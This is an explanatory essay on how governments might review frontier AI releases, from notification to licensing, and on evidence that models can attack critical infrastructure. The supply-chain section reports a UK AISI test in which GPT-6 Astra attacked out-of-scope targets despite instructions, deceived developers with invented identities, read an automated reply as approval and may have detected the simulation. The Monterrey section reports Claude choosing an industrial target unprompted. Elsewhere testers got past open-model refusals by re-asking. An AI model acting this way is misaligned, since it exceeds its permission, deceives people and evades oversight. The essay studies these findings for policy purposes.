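# Government Review of AI Model Releases: No Approval, Notification, or Security Review for Infrastructure Risk

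## What can a government do before an AI model is released?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as drafting a contract, writing software or answering chemistry questions, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in this sense. Legislators need a more precise threshold. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, sets it at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

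Some of these models can find software flaws that human experts missed, which can help a defender repair a hospital's network or an attacker break into it. Governments are therefore deciding whether a developer may release such a model freely, must tell the state first, or must wait for an official to examine it. The United States has not yet decided. In late November 2026, Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* described a federal approach that relies largely on voluntary safeguards, while several bills that would require testing before deployment had yet to become law.

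### The stages of release

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes a model's weights as the numerical parameters that define its behaviour. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. Most of what matters about a release depends on who has the weights and who can only send requests to a machine that somebody else controls.

Companies usually test and use a new model internally before releasing it. Even at this stage the model carries some risk, since someone could steal the weights or the model could do damage from inside the company. Every three months, large developers in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, as the National Law Review notes.

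The developer may next give access to trusted partners, organisations that use the model before the public does, usually to find and repair software flaws. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) attributes the restricted rollout to concern about the model's ability to discover vulnerabilities on its own, and Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) puts the number of testers at a few dozen: security vendors, large technology companies and the US government. A paid service opens the model to the public, but customers can only send requests over the internet, and the weights stay on servers the developer controls. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

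Access can be withdrawn at every stage except the last. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer who hosts a model can still monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, update safeguards, cut off a customer or discontinue the model. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's frontier models were unavailable for nineteen days after a US export-control order, as De Mooy (2026) recounts in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Withdrawing access does not disable attack code that a customer has already written with the model.

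Once someone downloads the model, the developer loses all of those controls over that copy. The new owner can remove the safeguards, retrain the model for another purpose and pass it on. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call such releases one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. They also describe the benefits of openness, including independent scrutiny, safety research that needs direct access to the weights, and the freedom for a hospital or a utility to run a model on its own premises.

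People who can download a model cannot always run it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run the model. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. The hardware requirement somewhat reduces the risk from amateurs but does little to reduce the risk from hostile states.

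The time between stages varies widely, and it determines how much warning a government gets if it first hears of a model from the public announcement. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* records 264 days between OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 and the publication of its largest weights. The interval for Kimi K3 was eleven days, during which Moonshot offered the model as a hosted service. Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss were released with open weights on the day they were announced.

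### Five options, in order of burden

A government's options differ in who must act, what happens if the government does nothing, and who can stop a release. The second difference deserves the most attention because agencies run short of staff and miss deadlines, and the rule's default then determines whether the model can be released.

| Option | Who must act | If the government does nothing | Who can stop the release |
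|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | Nobody | Release goes ahead | The developer; the government only through powers it holds for other purposes |
| Notification | The developer files a notice | Release goes ahead | As with no approval, but officials know what is coming |
| Notification with a waiting period | The developer files a notice and waits | Release goes ahead when the period ends | The rule itself blocks release until the period ends; after that the government needs a separate power |
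| Triggered review | The developer submits a model that meets the stated condition; the government examines it | Depends on the law: release at the deadline, or continued delay | The reviewing agency, or a court at its request |
| Licensing | The developer of every covered model applies; the government decides | The model stays unreleased | The licensing agency, by refusing or by failing to answer |

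In a hypothetical case, a company called Calder Labs finishes training a model named Heron in January. In the company's own tests, Heron finds previously unknown flaws in remote-access software that many water utilities use, and writes working attacks for some of them. Calder plans to give Heron to trusted partners on 1 March, sell access from 1 April and publish the weights on 1 June.

With no approval rule, Calder can keep or change its dates as it chooses. It might well hold Heron back, since developers have held models back without being asked. If officials learn of the water-utility results from a newspaper in April, they can still use a general power, as the US Commerce Department did when it applied export controls against Anthropic. An order to Calder after 1 June would not affect the copies already downloaded.

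Under a notification duty, Calder sends the government a description of Heron and its test results, say on 15 February. An official who reads them can warn the utilities and ask Calder to delay the release, but Calder may refuse. If no official reads them, the release schedule doesn't change. California's law imposes a similar duty. A large developer must publish a report on a new frontier model's capabilities and safety assessments before deploying it, but doesn't need anyone's consent to deploy.

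If the rule also required a thirty-day waiting period, the same notice would delay Heron until 17 March, sixteen days after the planned start with partners. Calder would have lost no time if it had filed in late January. The burden therefore depends heavily on how early a developer knows enough to file, and also on which stage of release the wait applies to. A rule that applied only to open weights would not affect the March and April dates. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of June 2026, provides for voluntary government access up to thirty days before the trusted-partner stage. When a compulsory wait expires, Calder may release Heron even if officials are alarmed, unless some other law lets them intervene.

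A triggered review requires more of Calder and nothing of most other developers. A model is reviewed only if it meets a set condition, such as an amount of training computation or a capability test result. Suppose the condition is the ability to write working attacks on widely used software. Heron meets it and is reviewed, while Calder's smaller model for summarising documents doesn't and is released without a review. Examiners then test Heron and decide what happens next. De Mooy wants them to choose from only five options: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay for more evidence, or restriction under a legal authority that the government must name.

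De Mooy also wants release to be allowed by default if the review period ends without a decision, a rule lawyers call deemed clearance. It stops an agency from blocking a product through neglect or for political reasons it never has to state. But if the agency was overstretched, the public would bear the risk, because Heron's weights would be released unexamined and nobody could recall them. A legislature could apply deemed clearance to the paid service and require an explicit decision for the weights.

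A government can separate the power to examine a model from the power to stop its release. Anthropic, which would itself be subject to the rules, has circulated a draft federal bill under which only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Calder would keep its release dates unless the government could show in court that Heron posed such a danger.

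Licensing reverses the default by requiring the developer of any covered model to get permission before release, whatever the model's tests show. Calder cannot release Heron until an official approves it, and no response counts as a refusal. The White House ruled out reading its order this way by including a clause that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

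The table ranks the options by how much they burden a model that the rule covers, but the order can change across a whole industry. A thirty-day wait for every frontier model could burden developers more in total than a review that delays two models a year by sixty days each. Governments can also combine the options, for example by requiring notice from every frontier developer and using the notices to choose the few models that need examination.

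### The agencies

Four public bodies recur in these arrangements. The National Security Agency (NSA) conducts signals intelligence for the US and protects classified government networks. Under Executive Order 14409, its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018 inside the Department of Homeland Security, coordinates the protection of civilian infrastructure. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Google and Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to give the government early access to models through CAISI, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government.

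### Critical infrastructure and the machines that run it

Congress defined critical infrastructure in 2001, and the definition now stands in the U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection*, at 42 U.S.C. 5195c(e). It covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, that the country depends on so heavily that their failure or destruction would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, on the economy, or on the health or safety of the public. Harm to any one of these is enough. CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Sectors* names sixteen official sectors:

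- chemicals
- commercial facilities
- communications
- critical manufacturing
- dams
- the defence industrial base
- emergency services
- energy
- financial services
- food and agriculture
- government services and facilities
- healthcare and public health
- information technology
- nuclear reactors, materials and waste
- transportation systems
- water and wastewater

Not every asset in a critical infrastructure sector is itself critical, and officials have struggled to decide which ones are. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that a federal database of important assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, by which time it included petting zoos and water parks. A later list applied minimum levels of deaths, economic loss, length of mass evacuation and harm to national security. It held 1,404 assets in May 2021, 88 of them in the top tier.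 A review rule for models that "endanger critical infrastructure" would face the same problem. The phrase could cover a great many models or hardly any, depending on how severe a loss the drafters had in mind.

Power companies and hospitals have two kinds of computer system, and attacks on them differ a good deal. The office network handles email, billing and records. Operational technology controls physical processes, such as opening valves, spinning turbines and tripping breakers. Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023) compare the two in *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, written for the US standards agency NIST. On an office network, the main concern is usually keeping data secret and accurate, and staff can often restart a faulty machine. With operational technology, human safety comes first, and even a momentary stop may be unacceptable.

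Operational technology also takes longer to repair. Office equipment lasts three to five years and often receives software updates automatically, while operational technology commonly stays in place for ten to fifteen years, sometimes on operating systems whose makers no longer issue fixes. Engineers must test each update thoroughly, and they schedule outages days or weeks ahead. If Heron's partners found a flaw in a utility's billing software, thirty days might be ample time to fix it, but if the flaw were in the pump controllers, thirty days could pass before the first planned shutdown. Isolation gave older control systems some protection, but Stouffer and colleagues note that operators have steadily connected them to corporate networks, so an intruder on the office network may be able to reach the plant.

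### Proportionality

A measure is proportionate if its burden matches the likelihood and size of the harm it prevents, and if no lighter measure would work as well.

To use made-up figures for Heron, suppose a month's delay costs Calder and its customers $40 million, and a review would cut the chance of a $10 billion attack on water systems from 2% to 1%. The expected saving is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, so the review passes the first part. If the review only cut the chance from 0.2% to 0.1%, the expected saving would be $10 million, less than the cost of the delay, and the review would fail the first part. If a simple notice costing $1 million gave utilities enough warning to achieve the full cut from 2% to 1%, the review would fail the second part, regardless of how serious the danger was.

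Governments must choose between a review and a lighter measure without precise figures. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. How a model is released affects how much harm a mistake can do. If a lighter measure fails for a paid service, the government can still have access cut off to limit further damage. It cannot do this once open weights have been downloaded, so for those models a lighter measure does as well as a review only if it works before downloads begin.

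## How could an AI model endanger critical infrastructure?

An attacker using a model like Heron against a utility would still have to get through several steps, and the model might help greatly with one and be useless for the next. The attacker first needs a software flaw, a mistake that lets an outsider do things the software's makers never intended. The attacker then has to use that flaw, or a stolen password, to get into the organisation. The first machine reached is often an unimportant one, such as a receptionist's laptop, so the attacker must move through the network, collecting passwords and permissions on the way. At a water company or a power plant, the attacker must also cross from the office network to the operational technology. Finally, the attacker has to make the equipment do something harmful despite the safety devices and human operators working to prevent it.

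At some organisations, such as banks and hospitals, an intruder who controls the office network can do great harm by stopping the service, without going on to attack physical equipment. A bank has no pumps or turbines, and a hospital that loses its patient records may have to turn ambulances away even if every ventilator works.

Public evidence that AI models help attackers is strongest for finding flaws and moving through a network. It is weaker for gaining entry, and very limited for attacking operational technology and causing physical damage.

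### Finding flaws: Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic's Claude Mythos And 'Project Glasswing'*, the company claimed that the model had already turned up thousands of serious flaws, and that no major operating system or web browser was free of them. It also claimed that AI models could now outperform all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic was describing a product it sells, and outsiders can't easily check flaws that it keeps secret until they are fixed.

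Anthropic chose the model's trusted partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) listed Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among the partners at launch. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could scan their own code and open-source code, and it committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company extended access to about 150 new organisations on 2 June, which roughly quadrupled the number with access in eight weeks.

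Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports one argument from sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating, which is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a good reason not to treat Mythos Preview as unique, but it gives little reason to doubt the danger, since a capability is harder to contain when two companies have it.

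Outside testers have found similar abilities. UK AISI uses narrow tasks to test whether a model can find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The institute also estimates the length of the longest tasks that models can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its November 2025 estimate of every eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, and UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that its tasks are no longer long enough to measure these models' abilities properly.

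Tests on real products have produced more mixed results. Irregular, a company that evaluates models for security risks, sets them objectives on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the OpenAI model found and exploited zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker, in systems that included mobile operating systems and databases. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, found several more that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. But most of the medium and hard challenges in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". These models can find serious flaws in widely used products, but they can't reliably break into a specific product chosen by an attacker.

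### Gaining entry

UK AISI's best-known tests assume that the attacker is already inside, so they provide little evidence about this step. In September 2026 the institute published a different kind of test, relevant to an indirect way in called a supply-chain attack. The attacker corrupts software that the target already trusts, and the target installs it. A utility whose staff never open a suspicious email could still let an attacker in by installing a routine update.

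*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a security test that UK AISI gave OpenAI's models in a simulation, with no live systems involved, to see whether they would attack software outside the test's scope. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and inserted malicious code into open-source projects. It often asked for permission first, and sometimes took the automated reply, which told it to use its best judgement, as approval. When UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets.

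The classifiers that normally block such activity were off. The model may also have detected that it was in a simulation and behaved differently, which UK AISI considers the main limitation of the test. The 29.2% figure is a rate of misbehaviour, so it doesn't estimate how often an attack ordered by a criminal would succeed. The test does show that Astra can complete a supply-chain attack, at least against simulated developers.

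There is also some evidence from live systems. In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into several real organisations. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model exploiting the progress that a different model had made against the same target, which saved it time and money. An organisation that does not fully clean up after a break-in may therefore make the next one quicker and cheaper.

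### Moving through a network

To test this step, UK AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model tries to complete a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company's network, with about 20 machines on four subnets. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and the institute estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model may use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes.

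Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later saved version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank models that score so closely, but they do establish that several models could finish in 2026, which no earlier model had done.

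The Last Ones was easier to attack because it had no defenders or defensive software and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the US security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research domains, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. The designers did not plan a route through it. The models had to gain administrative control of the research domain without being told how.

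On 1 December 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models solved the Zero Energy cybersecurity simulation in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

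Zero Energy leaves out a good deal as well. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) goes through the caveats:

- The models ran without their safeguards.
- A misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so they skipped much of the entry step, although they still had no passwords.
- One of Windows' stronger protections was off because it didn't work well with the simulation.
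- The network had no cloud services, no real users and none of the old clutter that real companies accumulate.
- Nobody was watching, human or AI, to respond to an alarm.

The lack of defenders probably matters most. A model in an unwatched range can spend fifteen hours on noisy experiments, while in a well-run company an alarm in the first hour might end the attack. Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol was weak at operational security, which includes avoiding detection, and at time-sensitive decisions. An active defender would test both skills. It is not known whether the Astra models have improved at them, and Zero Energy could not establish this.

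Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. Zero Energy is an easier target than a large bank with a security team on duty all night, but it may well be a harder one than a small water company with an old network and nobody on duty.

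### Reaching the machines that do the work

UK AISI has published less about operational technology. It built a range called "Cooling Tower" to test models on attacks against such systems. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure there was almost no guide to its skill with industrial equipment. The later checkpoint finished in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. Cooling Tower had no defenders either, and the model began with access to the network.

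The best-documented real case comes from Mexico, where an unknown attacker compromised several government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials and asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to examine the part concerning the water and drainage utility serving Monterrey. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to carry out core parts of the intrusion. According to Smart Water Magazine, the attacker used Claude for most of the technical work and the GPT models for analysis.

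The attacker badly compromised the utility's office systems in January. According to WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), Claude then identified an interface to the industrial equipment as a valuable target, although nobody had asked it to look for operational technology. It recommended trying passwords on the interface and tried them itself, but the attempts failed.

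Investigators have confirmed that AI carried out much of an attack on a utility. They also confirmed that the attack did not reach the machinery; an ordinary login screen was enough to stop it. The case doesn't show whether a competent attacker would have got as far without AI. Its most worrying detail is that Claude identified the industrial target unprompted. Attackers who know office networks often can't recognise a control system, and a model that can identify one for them removes a barrier that used to protect utilities.

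Other cases rest on weaker evidence. In late November 2026 an attack took down online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Engadget called it an AI-powered hack. A Turkish report, TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, in effect did the same, and said the outage lasted five days and affected millions of people. The government had not said who was responsible, and investigators had not published evidence that AI was involved.

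Neither Monterrey nor Zero Energy offers any evidence about the last step, causing physical damage. An attacker who reaches a pump controller still has to know what the pump does in that particular plant and how the operators will respond when it malfunctions. A model might help with this, particularly if the attacker has stolen the plant's drawings. At present that is a guess, and a government that wants to justify a review by the danger of burst mains or blackouts has to admit that it is. It has much stronger reasons to worry about hospitals, banks and public offices, where an attacker can do the damage from the office network.

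### The same models help defenders

A company defending its own software has advantages over an attacker using the same model because it owns the source code, can test openly and can take its time. If the company gets the model first, it can repair flaws before most attackers can look for them. OpenAI makes this argument for its Daybreak programme, which gives approved defenders versions of its models with fewer restrictions. One tier covers everyday work such as reviewing code and responding to incidents, and a second offers specialised models for authorised attack research.

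Ordinary safeguards can hinder cyber defenders, because a request to test a flaw looks much the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models. Rules that make every model more cautious therefore weaken security in some ways while improving it in others.

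Defenders have only a short head start before open-weight models catch up with closed ones. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models it had tested performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The open models were also cheap to run, and their safeguards hardly hindered the testers, who asked again a few times when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have been due between August and November 2026. The institute cautions that open models may not repeat the jump Mythos Preview made, and its joint assessment with CAISI found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed US models.

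Giving defenders early access to a model may matter more than delaying its release. Suppose Calder holds Heron back for thirty days and nobody else uses it during that time. The water utilities' remote-access software will still have the same flaws when the delay ends, and other companies' models will have improved in the meantime. If the software's maker has Heron for those thirty days, it can find the flaws and start repairing them. Some delay is still necessary, since defenders have no head start if attackers get the model on the same day.

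Even the large companies in Project Glasswing reached a limit on how much work they could do. Anthropic found that progress used to depend on how fast people could find flaws, but now depends on how fast they can verify, disclose and patch them. Operators then have to install the patches. Haigh wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, which is difficult when operational technology requires testing and planned shutdowns. Small utilities are probably slower still. A town's water company may have no full-time security staff, depend on a contractor for its control system, and have no spare equipment for testing updates.

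A published fix can increase the danger to an operator that is slow to install it, because attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. Models are good at exploiting this kind of information. In OpenAI's testing, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write working attacks for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. If a vendor publishes a fix in April and a utility can't install it until a shutdown in September, anyone with a model like Astra has five months to exploit the flaw.

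Early access for software makers is therefore not enough for a small utility, which also needs to know which of its own systems are exposed. UK AISI used frontier models to search its own research platform for misconfigurations, and a utility, or a public body acting for many utilities, could do the same. Most of the problems such a search finds don't need a vendor's patch. The NCSC's advice includes taking systems off the internet if they don't need it, disconnecting old equipment that nobody can patch or monitor, and practising how to isolate a compromised system while keeping essential services running. A utility whose next shutdown is in September can do much of this in the spring, if someone warns it in time.

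## Should every release need approval, or none?

A strict licensing law would keep Heron from attackers until an official approved it, but also from the company that has to repair the utilities' software. With no approval rule, Calder alone would decide how much warning the utilities get. Few people defend either extreme. Most supporters of licensing would apply it only to the most dangerous models, and some opponents accept lighter rules. The two sides disagree about whether a developer should need the government's consent before releasing a powerful model.

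### The case for licensing

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for licences. Its 24 authors, who did not necessarily all endorse every claim, came from universities, research institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper suggested that a developer might need a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one, since a model can be stolen before its release. The developer would have to meet safety standards to get and keep the licence. Airlines, power generators, drug makers and banks already work under similar rules.

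Unlike a fine, a licence requirement applies before any harm occurs, which matters because some releases cannot be undone. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model. Anderljung and colleagues recount that within a week people had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. No penalty could have brought the copies back. This is a strong reason to require permission before a developer publishes dangerous weights, but a weaker one for a paid service, which the developer can shut down.

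Developers also gain from a release while other people bear much of the risk. Calder would collect the revenue from selling Heron, but if criminals used the model against water companies, most of the harm would fall on those companies and the households they supply, who never agreed to the risk. Calder's managers could be honest about the danger and still accept more of it than the public would.

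Outsiders can't easily check a developer's claims about its own model. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Even METR, a nonprofit that tests models before release, depends on developers for access and receives computing credits from them.

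An independent auditor with the right access could insist on seeing everything, just as a licensing agency could. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), co-written by Miles Brundage, one of the 2023 authors, proposes that third parties use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims. It defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. On this view, publishing more information would not be enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. The difficulty of checking claims is therefore a reason to require inspection, which a government could do without making developers get its approval for every release.

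About six months later, Anderljung and Korinek (2024), who had also co-written the 2023 paper, called in *Frontier AI Regulation* for strong oversight, transparent reporting requirements and effective risk management for the most advanced systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in June 2026. He wants developers to put frontier models through technical testing and audits, and the government to block or reverse the release of any model that fails, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

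The 2023 paper, though known as a case for licensing, reserved licences for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other forms of regulation looked inadequate. It warned that licensing the models of its day could be excessive. The hacking results of 2026 come close to meeting the condition about harm, at least for banks and hospitals. It is harder to show that other regulation is inadequate, because the US has hardly tried compulsory measures short of a licence. Anderljung and colleagues also warned that an agency without enough expertise could fall under the influence of the companies it regulates, and that early rules could become hard to change before anyone knew whether they worked.

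### Is an AI model like a drug?

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that officials were studying a possible order on new AI models. Under it, developers would release a model only once it had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug in the United States. The company names a disease, a group of patients and a dose. It runs trials that measure an outcome chosen in advance, such as the share of patients still alive after five years. The agency weighs any benefit against the side effects. Doctors may later prescribe the drug for something else, but the agency has at least one defined use to judge.

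Heron has no defined use and no endpoint for a trial to measure. One customer might have it draft contracts, another might have it check the code in a pump controller, and a third might use it to try to break into a hospital's network. No trial could establish that it is safe for all these uses. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, makes a similar objection in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He doubts that a single licensing body could cover the whole range of risks from a general-purpose technology.

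Drugs and AI models also put different people at risk. A patient accepts a drug's side effects in the hope of a cure, but a household that loses its water may never have used Heron. Amodei's comparison with aircraft is closer in this respect, since a crash can kill people on the ground. But an airliner also has a defined job, so his comparison is as weak as Hassett's as a guide to what to test.

The comparison holds up better if the regulator assesses a particular harm rather than the model as a whole. Examiners could test only whether Heron can write working attacks on widely used software. Just Security describes hacking ability as a testable criterion, and a far less contested one than whether a model could help someone build a bioweapon. Passing such a test would mean that examiners had failed to get working attacks out of Heron with the methods and time they had, which is useful to know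 but falls well short of proving the model safe.

Drug approval also depends on an open, civilian regulator. The FDA takes public comment on its rules, publishes its evaluations and has to defend its decisions in court (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*), so a developer it refuses can read the reasons and challenge them. The draft order on AI would instead have given the testing to the NSA, which works in secret, and a developer would have much more trouble challenging a classified test. Trump put off signing the order in May, a retreat Fortune attributed partly to lobbying by technology executives.

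### China's approval system

China already has something close to a licensing system for public AI services. It calls the procedure filing, but Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) classes it under authorisation, registration and licensing. Providers must file if their services could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which covers most public chatbots. They do so through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. According to Digital Policy Alert, an application that calls a model someone else has already filed needs only a local registration. Live products must display their filing or registration number.

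Providers of these services must make an algorithm filing with the central regulator and a generative AI filing with the provincial one (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*). For the generative AI filing, the provider assesses its own service and submits the results. China's 2024 technical standard for these assessments mostly concerns training data and the model's output. The provider tests the model with at least 1,000 sample questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable on matters that include political content, discrimination and other people's legal rights.

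The number of generative AI services that have passed China's review rose from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later, according to *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025). *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026) reports 446 more in 2025, for a total of 748. The total reached 796 by the end of February 2026, and the regulator listed another 72 in March and April. These figures exclude refused and abandoned applications, so they don't give a pass rate.

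Beijing officials say the average filing time in the city has fallen from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). They credit one-to-one guidance for applicants. The figure covers only Beijing, which had 216 filed models, more than any other place in China. Companies elsewhere may wait longer.

Chinese officials cleared about 37 services a month in 2025, which shows that a government can process a large number of applications. This is much weaker evidence that approval protects infrastructure. A model could give acceptable answers to every sample question and still be very good at breaking into a hospital's network, and testing for that ability takes far more skill and time than reading answers.

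It also shows what a government can do with the power to approve releases. The advocacy group Human Rights in China describes how political requirements increasingly shape the design and operation of Chinese AI systems (HRIC, 2026). A democratic legislature could write a narrower law, but a developer that needs an official's approval would still have a reason to please that official on other matters.

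### The case for no approval

Several officials in the Trump administration rejected licensing outright. Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House AI adviser, said in a July 2026 interview, "There will not be an FDA for AI" (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). He objected to a central agency that would require "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out". David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, defended the order Trump signed in June by saying it expressly forbids a new licensing regime (NewsBusters, *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, 2026).

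Google can afford a team of lawyers more easily than a start-up can. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics warned that even the June order's voluntary review could become gatekeeping that favours established companies. Anderljung and colleagues, who favoured licences in some cases, also accepted that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply.

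A legislature could also exempt small developers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed this in July 2026 as part of a plan for an industry-funded standards body under government oversight. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, frontier developers would at first share models voluntarily for up to 30 days before release. Later they would have to pass the body's tests before deploying a model in the US market, while start-ups and academic systems would stay exempt. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI quickly endorsed the idea.

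An exemption would spare start-ups the paperwork, but it might not protect their sales. Hassabis expects companies to see testing as a mark of prestige. If hospitals and banks buy only tested models, an exempt start-up would lose those customers unless it could volunteer for the test and afford it.

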